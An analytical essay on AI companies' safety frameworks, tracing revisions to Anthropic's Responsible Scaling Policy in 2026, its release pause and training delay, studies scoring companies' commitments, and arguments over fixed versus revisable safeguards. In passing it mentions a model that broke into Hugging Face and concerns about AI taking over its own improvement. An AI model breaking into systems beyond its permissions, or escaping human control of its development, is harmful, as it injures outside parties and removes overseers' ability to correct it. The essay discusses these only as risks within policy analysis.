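Anthropic revised the new policy four times in less than five months. Version 3.1, of 2 April 2026, reworded the threshold for automating AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to double the pace of AI progress, which version 3.0 defined as compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Version 3.1 instead measures the doubling against the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI.

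In Anthropic's example of the new definition, computing power grows threefold and algorithms become three times as efficient in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Two such years would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9), so the pace has doubled if AI developers achieve that gain in one year.

Anthropic describes the edit as a clarification on its policy page, but acknowledges "some substantive changes" in the changelog. The new wording may reflect the danger better. But anyone can look up what happened between 2018 and 2024, while the pace of progress without AI's help has to be estimated, and Anthropic has most of the data.

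Version 3.1 also made explicit that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate. This provision added no obligation, but it became relevant in November.

Version 3.2 (29 April) gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of any Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Previously, Anthropic only had to consult the trust about the reviewers. The change improved the process, because a company that chooses its own reviewers can choose lenient ones.

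Version 3.3, of 26 May, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In April, a model would have met the threshold if it could significantly help a capable team plan a catastrophe "far beyond" COVID-19. By July, a model had to be able to replace one of a small number of world-leading specialists, but the catastrophe needed only to be comparable to COVID-19. The first change makes the threshold harder to reach and the second makes it easier, so it isn't obvious whether the revised threshold is stricter overall.

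Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July. By then, the research threshold was harder to meet than in April. Progress now has to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without AI's help, and also twice the fastest pace it has seen over at least three generations of models without much help from AI. Continuing the trend must also seem "likely" to bring further acceleration, whereas previously this only had to be possible.

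Anthropic also changed who sees the Risk Reports. In April, all staff with regular clearance were to receive the complete text. By July, Anthropic promised it to at least 200 employees, with a lightly redacted copy for the rest. This weakens an internal check, since the policy relies on employees to object if Anthropic redacts too much from the public version. In exchange, Anthropic now discloses the existence of every redaction in the public version and aims to give a brief reason for each.

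### The research threshold in November 2026

The exact definition of the threshold soon mattered. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July posed little catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains how close they were. Anthropic's August report had put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, and METR calculated from figures in the private version that the factor was 1.97. Using the numbers in Anthropic's example, that is a gain of about 76-fold in a year, compared with the 81-fold gain that would count as doubling. Most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned towards thinking that the threshold had not been crossed by July.

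On 10 November Anthropic stated in a filing for its stock market listing that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The policy allows this because a doubling counts whether Anthropic observes it or only expects it. Relying on a forecast is sensible when measurements come in late, but forecasts are very hard for outsiders to check, and Zinner notes that Anthropic had kept METR from publishing some of them.

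Under the old policy, meeting such a threshold without adequate safeguards would have required a pause. Under version 3, Anthropic has a list of tasks, including keeping and analysing logs of all critical AI development, systematically testing its models for misalignment, and pursuing security against the best-resourced attackers. Anthropic told investors it was still "evaluating the implications".

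It is unclear whether the threshold also triggers a duty to delay. Anthropic must delay if it will soon have a highly capable model and it is clear that no competitor will. Its forecast may well satisfy the first condition. The second looks doubtful, because chief executive Dario Amodei wrote later that month that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

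The rule requiring outside review for highly capable models has a similar problem. It applies to models that cross the threshold. Anthropic had concluded that its overall rate of progress met the threshold, but the day before the filing it had judged that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not.

### The release pause and the training delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei (2026) called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it down. He also disclosed that Anthropic had already paused some of its own work. The essay covers four separate measures, which some news coverage conflated.

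| Measure | What it applies to | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Release pause | General release of new frontier models | Until Anthropic improves its misuse classifiers, with no end date |
| Limits on internal use | Full internal deployment of one frontier model | While Anthropic continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls |
| Training delay | Pretraining, the first main stage of training, of the next model | At least six weeks, from November to January, and longer if safety progress falls short |
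| Waiting period | Use of each new frontier-advancing model in research to improve later ones | 14 days, as an experiment |

Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that the release was delayed by six weeks. Lotz and ABC News, in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), report that the six-week delay was to pretraining. Pretraining is almost certainly right, because Amodei gives no length for the release pause in the passage Johnson quotes. He says that Anthropic "recently paused the general release of new frontier models", which pushed back some launches, after finding that its classifiers were not good enough for more capable models. The pause covers general release, so it doesn't clearly rule out giving a new model to a small group of vetted users.

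No standing pledge seems to have required any of this. Anthropic promises in its policy to keep its weapons filters at least as robust as the first ones, but Amodei was applying a higher standard. Johnson connects the pause with hacking, for which the policy has no capability threshold. Amodei presented the measures as "voluntary and unilateral" and hoped to formalize them over time. But the training delay served two aims that also appear in the plan for the research threshold, better security for model weights and better alignment, so the policy may have influenced the decision without requiring it.

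Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei described six weeks as a very substantial delay in such a close race. Investors didn't seem to mind, since the shares closed 15.9% higher that day, although rumours of a codebreaking breakthrough were also circulating.

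Anthropic paused nine months after giving up its general promise to do so, which suggests that a company can act cautiously without a pledge. The missing pledge matters more for how the pause ends, because Anthropic decides when its classifiers meet what Amodei called "the standard that we believe more capable models require". As long as it maintains its ASL-3 protections, it could resume releases before then without breaking its policy.

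## What scoring studies find about promises kept and frameworks written

Two studies have each scored many companies. One scored public evidence that companies had kept the commitments they made to the White House in 2023. The other scored the text of safety frameworks, whether or not companies followed them. OpenAI got 83% for keeping its White House commitments and 33% for its framework. The two scores are compatible because a company can do most of what it promised in a loosely worded pledge and still have a framework with large gaps.

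### Evidence that companies kept the 2023 commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording. The red-teaming commitment became three indicators: whether a company tested its models internally, whether it brought in outside experts, and whether the tests covered every area of risk the commitment listed. The researchers gave a company a point only if they found enough evidence in material the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

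Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Two people answering yes-or-no questions at random would agree about half the time, so 75.6% is not especially high. The team traced much of the disagreement to ambiguous wording in the commitments.

The average score was 53.3%. OpenAI scored highest with 83.3% (25 of 30 points), ahead of Anthropic (80%), Google (76.7%) and Microsoft (73.3%). Apple scored lowest with 13.3%, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off.

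The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, and the eight that signed that September averaged 44.6%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish something. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the commitments better. The six highest scorers all signed in July and belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for sharing best practices. The only other July signatory, Inflection, scored 36.7%, below the September average. That suggests the gap depends more on the kind of company than on when it signed.

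A company could score zero on a commitment it had kept, because only one of the eight, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. It could, for example, run an excellent programme against insider threats but say nothing about it. The scoring could also be generous, because the researchers gave credit for helpful steps even when a company was also doing something that worked against them. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with child-safety organizations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child exploitation.

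### Disclosure promises and safeguard promises compared

The table shows the average score for each commitment. The middle column adds a distinction the study did not use, between process and safeguard commitments.

| Commitment | Kind | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Identify AI-generated sound and pictures | Safeguard | 92% |
| Report publicly on models | Process (disclosure) | 64% |
| Research risks to society | Process | 55% |
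| Share information | Process (disclosure) | 53% |
| Test with red teams | Process | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | Aspiration | 35% |
| Encourage outside reports of flaws | Safeguard | 34% |
| Protect unreleased model weights | Safeguard | 23% |

The two disclosure commitments scored much higher than two of the safeguard commitments but lower than the third. The four process commitments average about 52%, almost the same as the three safeguard commitments, which average about 50%.

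However, the score for identifying AI-generated content is inflated. Half of the sixteen companies had nothing to label because they made no audio or image models, yet each got the full four points, as many as Apple earned in total. The companies that did make such models still averaged 84%, the best result for any commitment.

Differences in how easily outsiders can check each promise may better explain the pattern. They can check reports and labels but not the security around model weights, which a company can't describe fully without helping thieves. The scoring method also favours disclosure promises, because publishing a report both keeps the promise and provides the evidence that it was kept.

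The score for protecting weights is therefore hard to interpret. It is also uncertain, because the study gives the average as 23% in one place and 17% in another, depending on whether Palantir gets full marks or none, though it is the lowest score either way.

The 34% score for encouraging outside reports of flaws is stronger evidence that companies did too little. They had committed to reward people who find problems, and they had good reason to publicize these programmes, since a reward nobody has heard of won't attract reports. Yet eight of the sixteen companies scored zero. Salesforce, for example, cited its reward programme as proof that it had kept the promise, but did not say that the programme covered its AI systems.

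Companies also kept some parts of their disclosure promises much better than others. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five earned the point for reporting safety evaluations. All sixteen had joined a forum for sharing information, through a consortium run by the US government, but only OpenAI and Anthropic could show an arrangement for sharing non-public information with the government.

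The study gives little support to the idea that companies keep process commitments better than substantive ones. Companies left the most evidence of keeping promises that were easy to see from outside or that also helped the business.

### Who published the framework promised in Seoul

The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework is much easier to check. The deadline was the opening of the French summit on 10 February 2025. Combining METR's counts with the dates of xAI's two versions gives this record for all twenty signatories:

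| Record | Companies |
|---|---|
| Framework in place before the pledge | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI |
| Framework published by March 2025 | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia |
| Draft in February 2025, final version in August | xAI |
| Only a narrower document | IBM, Samsung |
| No framework | 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu |

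Of the sixteen companies that signed in Seoul, ten had published at least a draft framework by March 2025. Magic and Nvidia had too, although they joined only three days before the deadline. 01.AI and MiniMax joined the same day, so their lateness was understandable at first, but less so as the months passed.

Nine days after the deadline, The Midas Project (2025) concluded that ten of the original sixteen companies had not publicly fulfilled every component of the Seoul commitments. The ten included Meta and xAI, even though Meta had published a framework a week before the deadline and xAI had published its draft. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-.

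According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, to at least twelve. METR's count reached twelve in March and stayed there, so nearly all of the growth came around the deadline. When the Future of Life Institute finished collecting evidence for its *AI Safety Index* (2026) on 3 June 2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) still had not published the frameworks they had promised more than two years earlier.

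DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud, like Mistral, have no framework, but they never signed the pledge. A study of kept promises would therefore mark down Mistral and leave out DeepSeek, although the public knows no more about how DeepSeek would handle a dangerous model than about how Mistral would.

### What the twelve frameworks commit companies to

Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover four equally weighted areas: identifying risks, analysing them, reducing them, and governance, which includes who makes decisions and who checks them. Each framework received a score from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with more credit for saying that a company "will" do something than that it "may".

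Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI (33%), G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores are low partly because 100% requires a framework as thorough as the best practice in industries that have managed deadly hazards for decades.

Comparing the companies with each other is more useful. A company that copied the best-scoring provision on every criterion from its peers would score 54%, three times the median. For example, it would take its encryption standards from Amazon, its risk committee from G42, its safety drills from Nvidia and its testing schedule from Anthropic. On 16 of the 65 criteria, a company outside the five leading developers scored best. That could mean the leaders have something to learn, but Stelling and colleagues also point out that ambitious promises are easier to publish if a company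 is under less pressure to carry them out.

The gap between the best available practice and the median is widest in governance, where the scores are 75% and 20%. It is much narrower in risk analysis, where they are 39% and 17%. One explanation is that companies could borrow good governance practices from banks or airlines but haven't, whereas nobody yet knows how to do good risk analysis for frontier AI.

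The frameworks are much clearer about how a company will make decisions than about what those decisions must achieve. Ten of the twelve scored at least 50% for explaining how the company decides whether to develop or release a model. None scored more than 10% for setting a measurable standard for safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. All twelve scored below 25% for defining how much risk the company would accept. Without such a limit, an outsider can check that the right people met and approved a launch, but not whether the risk was low enough to justify approval.

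Security is a partial exception. Amazon scored 74% for its security measures, while no company scored above 40% for its safeguards against misuse. Security teams can draw on long-established standards, which makes specific commitments easier to write. The frameworks were also weak on some procedures. Seven scored zero for internal audit, and no company promised to let outside evaluators report their findings without interference.

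Four companies got half marks for their commitment to pause, and none got more. Of the four, xAI had the weakest wording. It promises only that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks are "material and unjustifiable".

These scores are based on documents, so a careful company could score below a careless one that wrote a longer framework. According to Stelling and colleagues, xAI released its model Grok 4 without the usual safety document, even though its framework promised to share test results. Companies also earn marks for including a provision regardless of its quality, so a capability threshold would count even if it were set too high to catch any dangerous model.

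The scores depend on judgement as well. The line between a "partially addressed" criterion (25%) and a "moderately addressed" one (50%) is blurry. The researchers also worked at SaferAI, which had helped write the framework of G42, the company that came third. They disclose this and publish their reasoning for every score, so readers can check whether G42 got special treatment. Rankings also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta narrowly beat Google DeepMind in this study, but another scorecard, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5% because it also counts evidence such as safety research.

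### Two revisions that lost marks

Two companies, xAI and Google DeepMind, revised their frameworks while the study was under way, and both lost marks on several criteria.

In its February 2025 draft, xAI committed to having outside red teams test its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in an emergency. In the final version, published in August, xAI dropped the commitment to outside testing, said only that it "may notify" law enforcement, and removed the draft's specific capability thresholds. Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded the draft's thresholds on tests of hacking ability. A company is entitled to change a draft, and xAI may have had good reasons for thinking the old thresholds were wrong. But it gave no clear justification, and removing a threshold just after a model has passed it looks bad.

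Google DeepMind replaced the second version of its framework with a third in September 2025. The second version set a threshold for models that substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024. The third uses "historical rates" as the comparison, which gives outsiders no fixed period to look up. (Anthropic gave up a similar fixed baseline in April 2026.) Google DeepMind had also promised that it "will" update its safety cases (structured arguments that a model is safe enough) as it learned more. Now it may do so "if deemed necessary". The second version named three councils that oversee the framework, but the third mentions only an "appropriate governance function".

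Google DeepMind also broadened its framework, and the Future of Life Institute credits it with adding manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. A framework can therefore cover more dangers while committing the company to less on each one, and a single overall score doesn't show this.

Two cases are too few to show how common weakening is, but they show that it can happen through small edits that few readers would notice. Anthropic made a much bigger change in 2026 when it removed its general pause commitment, but it explained the change at length, and Stelling and colleagues cite it as an example of more transparent revision. Their scores for Anthropic use version 2.2, so they don't reflect that change.

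### Ratings from 2026

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index is more recent and much broader. It covers nine companies and 37 indicators, from whistleblowing policies to military use, and only four of the indicators concern safety frameworks. Seven experts graded the companies, and each decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades but kept the individual ones confidential. Readers therefore can't trace a grade to a particular sentence in a framework the way they can with SaferAI's scores.

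Anthropic got a B- for its framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud each got a D- without a framework, partly because they have dedicated safety teams and partly because the panel gave some credit for signing safety commitments. That credit is odd in Z.ai's case, since it signed the Seoul commitments and then failed to publish the framework they required.

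Anthropic and OpenAI also came first and second in SaferAI's study, but this is weaker confirmation than it seems because the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence. The institute's own panel did the grading, however.

The panel's main complaint about frameworks was that companies had retreated from promises to pause. The index lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta as having weakened or voided such promises. One reviewer thought that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The four cases are not equally clear. Anthropic gave up a general promise, but the evidence cited against OpenAI is the clause that lets it adjust its safeguards in response to competitors, and OpenAI's framework still promised to halt development of models at the Critical level.

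Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. That fairly describes the pause commitments, but the overall scores are more mixed. Of the seven companies that also appeared in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published the previous July, six had improved since then and only xAI had declined. Since the December 2025 edition, however, four companies' grades had fallen and only Meta's had risen. The institute has added indicators and a panel member since December, so small changes may mean little.

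Anthropic's overall score barely changed in the year it gave up its pause commitment, rising from 2.64 to 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. The score is an average over six areas, so it can easily hide the loss of one important promise. Comparing the old and new versions of a company's framework is a better way to find out whether it has kept a particular safeguard than looking at its grade.

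The index also has some evidence of what companies do, although the institute mostly has to assume that their own reports are truthful. It found that none of the nine companies had run human uplift trials on the flagship models it examined, but Anthropic had run them on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025. A company that promises only to "assess" risks can skip such trials without breaking its promise. OpenAI disclosed that outsiders finished testing its model only after a period of broad use inside the company. That may be too late if a model is dangerous to its own developer, as the one that broke into Hugging Face was to others.

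## Arguments for and against fixing safeguards in advance

A company could make its framework much less vague by naming its safeguards years ahead and promising to keep them. Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argues that such promises can make AI less safe. He worked with METR on the original idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, so he is criticizing a design he once promoted. In an earlier post, *We're Not Ready*, he disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in the company through her.

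He argues that the science is too young to show which safeguards are right, that a company with fixed thresholds is tempted to deny reaching them, that a company that pauses alone may let less careful rivals take the lead, and that an honest promise that can change is better than a strict one that the company will break. Much of this argument also appears in Anthropic's announcement of version 3.

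### Uncertainty about what works

A company that names a safeguard years ahead may name the wrong one. Karnofsky gives the example of Anthropic's security work under its old policy, when the company put a lot of effort into limiting how fast data can leave the computers that hold its model weights. He thinks this was a reasonable bet, but he worries that the company neglected duller security work that would have helped against more kinds of attack. Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 standard required. Some thought Anthropic was trying to stop even skilled employees with authorized access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought the standard excluded sophisticated insiders, and he believes Anthropic probably met that weaker requirement without the data limits.

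A badly chosen promise can take safety staff away from more useful projects, because they do much of the work of complying with it. People who find the promise unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose, or turn against safety rules in general.

Companies are also unsure how dangerous their models are. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can't argue convincingly that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they end.

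The case against fixing safeguards in advance is weaker than it seems. Uncertainty is greatest about safeguards for models several generations away, and Anthropic's first policy allowed for that by defining ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail and leaving the later levels mostly blank. The safeguards it defined turned out to be feasible, at what Anthropic calls reasonable cost. Version 3 also dropped the general promise to stop if adequate safeguards weren't ready, which a company can make without knowing what the safeguards will be.

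Critics can also argue that not knowing which protections would make a model safe is normally a reason to hold it back, just as an engineer who doesn't know what load a bridge will bear doesn't open it to traffic. Karnofsky accepts that things might be different if there were broad political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as necessary. Without that, he thinks one company's caution achieves little. The argument from uncertainty therefore depends heavily on the argument about competition.

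### The temptation to deny reaching a threshold

Under the old policy, Anthropic would have had to protect its most capable future models against state-backed thieves. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance its models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to have the protections ready in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or doing something equally drastic. Anthropic also decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it could have done itself enormous harm by honestly finding that one had.

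Karnofsky reports feeling great pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities and that protections were on track. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable judgments, but he wanted to be rid of the pressure. A Risk Report only has to describe the level of risk, whatever it is, so the company has less to lose by being frank.

Anthropic's conduct in 2026 fits this account. In February, under its old policy, it concluded that it had not reached its research threshold. In November, under version 3, it announced that it had met the redefined one. But its models had become much more capable in between, and it made the announcement in a stock market filing, where concealment can bring legal trouble, so this one before-and-after comparison can't show which explanation is right.

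The activation of ASL-3 in May 2025 suggests a narrower version of the claim. Anthropic had a fixed threshold then too, but it applied the safeguards before it had established that the model needed them. A company is probably more tempted to deny that a model has crossed a threshold when the required response would do the company more harm. Anthropic could add filters and security controls and stay in business, whereas a pause of several years might have threatened its survival.

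Another remedy is to keep the consequences and have an outside judge decide whether a capability threshold has been crossed. This could work as it does in sport, where athletes who would lose a medal for doping have every reason to deny it, so sports bodies keep the penalty and get someone else to test their blood. Frankness is also worth less if nothing follows from it. Williams and Freund expect that a Risk Report that found the risk unacceptable but still justified a release would provoke much less reaction than a pause.

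### Rivals who would not hold back

Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pause commitment, according to its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, was that it wouldn't help anyone for the company to stop training models while its competitors were "blazing ahead" (quoted in blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*). On this view, if Anthropic paused, it would lose its influence and its ability to study the most capable models, and the world would be no safer.

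A common reply is that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company there would most like to race while the others pause. Its second choice is for everyone to pause, its third is for everyone to race, and its last is to pause alone. Every company therefore races, although all would prefer a general pause. A believable promise to pause if the others do could help bring one about.

Karnofsky thinks this is the wrong model. He believes some companies not far behind the leaders would see a rival's pause as an opportunity rather than a warning. If such a company would rather have everyone race than everyone pause, rivals can't persuade it to pause by offering to pause too.

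He also doubts that a pause by a single company would work as a warning. For a long period, a company may be unable either to show that its models are safe or to convince others that they are dangerous. He expects that a company that paused during this period would seem to be raising a false alarm.

Even if he is right about rivals, that is a reason to make the promise conditional, which the escape clause in Anthropic's old promise had already done. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is now willing to cross thresholds before anyone else, even when the risk it adds is not small. He also expects other companies to become less willing to make sacrifices for safety once the most safety-conscious one endorses the reasoning behind the race.

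Williams and Freund accept that competition is a real problem, but conclude that Anthropic should therefore push harder for regulation than it did in early 2026. Amodei went some way towards this in November by proposing principles for AI legislation, including a speed limit intended to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement (listed in Mowshowitz 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*).

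Amodei's essay also disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. Karnofsky had written in February that he did not believe any frontier company would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like Anthropic's. He may still be right, since no standing pledge seems to have required the pause. But the pause shows that a leading company can exercise some restraint without a guarantee from its rivals, though it is too early to tell whether those rivals will take advantage. Mowshowitz had promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at serious sacrifice to itself. This pause may turn out to be too short, or too small a sacrifice, to count.

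### Honest promises and strict ones

Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options in February 2026. It could keep the pause commitment and pause, which would have meant falling behind. It could keep the commitment and later use the escape clause, which would have given it a reason to argue that its models added little risk even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something else. They prefer the third option.

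Several of Anthropic's harshest critics agree with the company on this. Mowshowitz thinks announcing a change early is much better than breaking a promise quietly or rewriting it just before a release. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thought people should hold the company to account for breaking its word. These views are compatible, just as a borrower who can't meet the terms of a loan should say so as early as possible but still owes the money.

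Karnofsky and Mowshowitz disagree about how people should react when a company revises a commitment. Karnofsky complains that many treated the old policy as a "sacred cow". He wants them to judge each change on its merits, without assuming that a looser rule is worse. Mowshowitz replies that anger at broken promises was what enforced them. If critics took Karnofsky's advice, companies would face less backlash for revising a commitment, and every later promise would bind them less.

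Mowshowitz seems right about the effect, especially because outsiders rarely know enough to judge a change on its merits. But harsh reactions to revisions also make companies reluctant to promise much. Karnofsky writes that he would have argued for a far less ambitious policy in 2023 if he had known how people would treat later changes. If critics punish every loosening, companies may keep their promises but will probably make fewer and smaller ones.

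### People who relied on the pause

A promise matters most when it conflicts with a company's interests, because a company needs no promise to do what already suits it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, argued to Anthropic's staff, in an exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces, that the whole point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions turn unfavourable. He alleged that Anthropic had used the apparent firmness of its policy to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules.

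Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, agreed that the policy had played some role in recruitment. He also wrote that the company and many of its employees had made the early commitments sound much more ironclad than they turned out to be. He called this poor judgement and counted himself among those responsible. But he disputed the claim about regulation, because he saw the aim as showing that such commitments worked, so that governments would be more likely to write them into law.

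Other critics described what Anthropic employees had told them. Habryka says that employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses, whose crew tied him up so that he could not follow the Sirens. Ruben Bloom says that people at Anthropic told him in 2022 not to worry because the company would not push the frontier of AI abilities. After it did, he says, the safety policy became the reason not to worry, and that assurance failed too.

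These recollections come mostly from people who were already critical of Anthropic, so they can't show how many others relied on the pause. Thomas's concession from inside the company makes them more credible. Anthropic may also have lost goodwill in the AI safety community, which it had once counted as its closest ally. By November, Nolan was reporting mounting criticism from that community.

Karnofsky himself provides the best evidence that a fixed promise can change what a company does. He believes Anthropic's models resist misuse for chemical and biological weapons better than they would have without something like the old policy. Developing filters was part of the work, but engineers also had to build them into the company's products and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide who could have an exemption, and make sure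 partners selling the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, and the policy gave them a common goal.

Karnofsky thinks it worked because everyone knew that Anthropic's leaders had publicly backed the goal. He expects the Roadmap to work the same way, since missing a target would embarrass the company, annoy its leaders and show up in performance reviews. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations can create enough pressure. Anthropic met one Roadmap goal, on testing its own filters, ahead of schedule, which supports Karnofsky's view. But that goal never required the company to hold back a product, so it is weak evidence of what happens when a goal conflicts with a launch.

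### A standard that outsiders can use

Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on public risk reports in version 3, but he worried about losing fixed thresholds. Without them, danger may grow so gradually that no single release causes alarm. If each new model were 10% more dangerous than the last, no single step would look dramatic, but after ten models the danger would be about 2.6 times the original level. A fixed limit at double the original level would stop the eighth model.

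Karnofsky answers that outsiders can compare what companies publish and press the weaker ones to improve. This would help people identify the most careful company, but that company may still not be careful enough. Thomas wanted critics to ask whether version 3 is good for safety, and complained that few would. Mowshowitz replied that a statement is much harder to criticize productively if the company isn't committed to it.

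The remaining argument for substantive commitments is that a company that sets its own standards can always meet them. Williams and Freund describe Anthropic as effectively "grading its own homework", because it sets its goals, judges its progress and decides what to redact. But fixing the safeguards in advance doesn't solve this if the company also defines them. Anthropic acknowledges that it could have kept its old structure and defined the later safety levels so that compliance was easy, but it rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy. Another company might do it, and its commitments would look just as strict. The argument therefore supports having someone else set the standards more than it supports fixing safeguards in advance.

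Williams and Freund have a mixed view of version 3. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive as they studied it, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. They note that Anthropic did not lower any protection it already had. They think whether the change does good overall will depend on how Anthropic carries it out and how other companies respond. They would also have liked more firm commitments, such as minimum staffing or funding for the Roadmap's goals, and board approval before deploying a model above a certain level of capability. Anthropic could make either commitment without knowing which safeguards will work, so that uncertainty is not a reason to refuse.

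### Following a procedure without reaching its goal

Researchers who study organizations use the term "decoupling" for the gap between what an organization adopts and what it achieves. Early research looked at organizations that adopted a policy for show and carried on as before. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that another kind, means–ends decoupling, has become more common and matters more. It occurs when an organization carries out its policy faithfully but misses the goal because the policy was a poor means to it.

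*From Policy-Practice to Means-Ends Decoupling in Organizations* (Jabbouri, Schneckenberg and Truong, 2022) gives two examples. The British police adopted part-time working, but the number of part-time posts barely rose. The partners in a research consortium put substantial resources into a joint project but failed to achieve its aim. In a related case, De Bree and Stoopendaal (2018) report that Dutch hospitals had to have management systems for patient safety, yet did not always control risks well enough.

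An AI company could fail in the same way. Without breaking a promise or faking anything, it could publish every Risk Report on time, fill in every section, explain every redaction, and then release a model that is far too dangerous. Karnofsky admits that version 3 requires Anthropic to publish Risk Reports and Roadmaps but doesn't require them to be good.

Bromley and Powell expect that when organizations monitor activities whose link to the goal is unclear, their internal structures become more complicated, reform never ends, and resources shift away from the main purpose. Anthropic's policy slightly resembles this pattern, since it has become more elaborate and has gone through nine versions in under three years. That doesn't prove the pattern applies, because a young science would also produce frequent revisions.

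The same research also identifies a risk of fixing safeguards in advance. Wijen (2014), in *Means Versus Ends in Opaque Institutional Fields*, discusses areas where outsiders struggle to see what organizations do, identify causes and effects, and measure results. All three problems apply to frontier AI. To prevent sham compliance in such areas, rule-makers write concrete, uniform rules and attach strong incentives. But uniform rules fit complicated and varied situations badly, and they discourage people from using their judgement. These rules may therefore improve compliance but make organizations less likely to achieve the rules' purpose.

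Karnofsky's worry about security fits this pattern. If he is right, Anthropic worked hard on a specific control and may have neglected measures that would have protected it better. Looser rules would have let the company choose those measures, but also let it do very little. Wijen's argument explains why neither kind of promise is clearly better, but it is theoretical, and he illustrates it with sustainability labels for goods such as timber and fish. Studies disagree about whether those labels help.

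*How Companies Restrain Means–Ends Decoupling* (2024) argues that research on corporate responsibility must shift from studying whether companies carry out their programmes to studying what effect the programmes have. Studies that score AI companies mostly look at published evidence and the wording of frameworks, so a company could do well on both without having reduced the risk.

### Designs that combine fixed and revisable promises

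A company can limit how it changes its safeguards without fixing all of them in advance. It could set minimum safeguards that stay fixed and more ambitious goals that it may revise, give notice before it weakens a safeguard, or have an outside body approve changes. These options address different objections, and a company could adopt all three.

| Objection | Fixed floor | Advance notice | Outside approval |
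|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows which safeguards will work | Met, if the floor contains only proven ones | Met, since the rules can still change | Met, since the rules can still change |
| A company may deny reaching a threshold | Partly met, since admitting it costs less | Not met | Met only if the outside body also judges the thresholds |
| Rivals may not hold back | Mostly met, since the floor is affordable | Partly met, since the company can respond after a delay | Partly met, if the outside body takes rivals into account |
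| Outsiders need a fixed standard | Met for whatever the floor covers | Met until the notice runs out | Partly met |
| A company can rewrite its own test | Not met if the company defines the floor | Delayed | Met |

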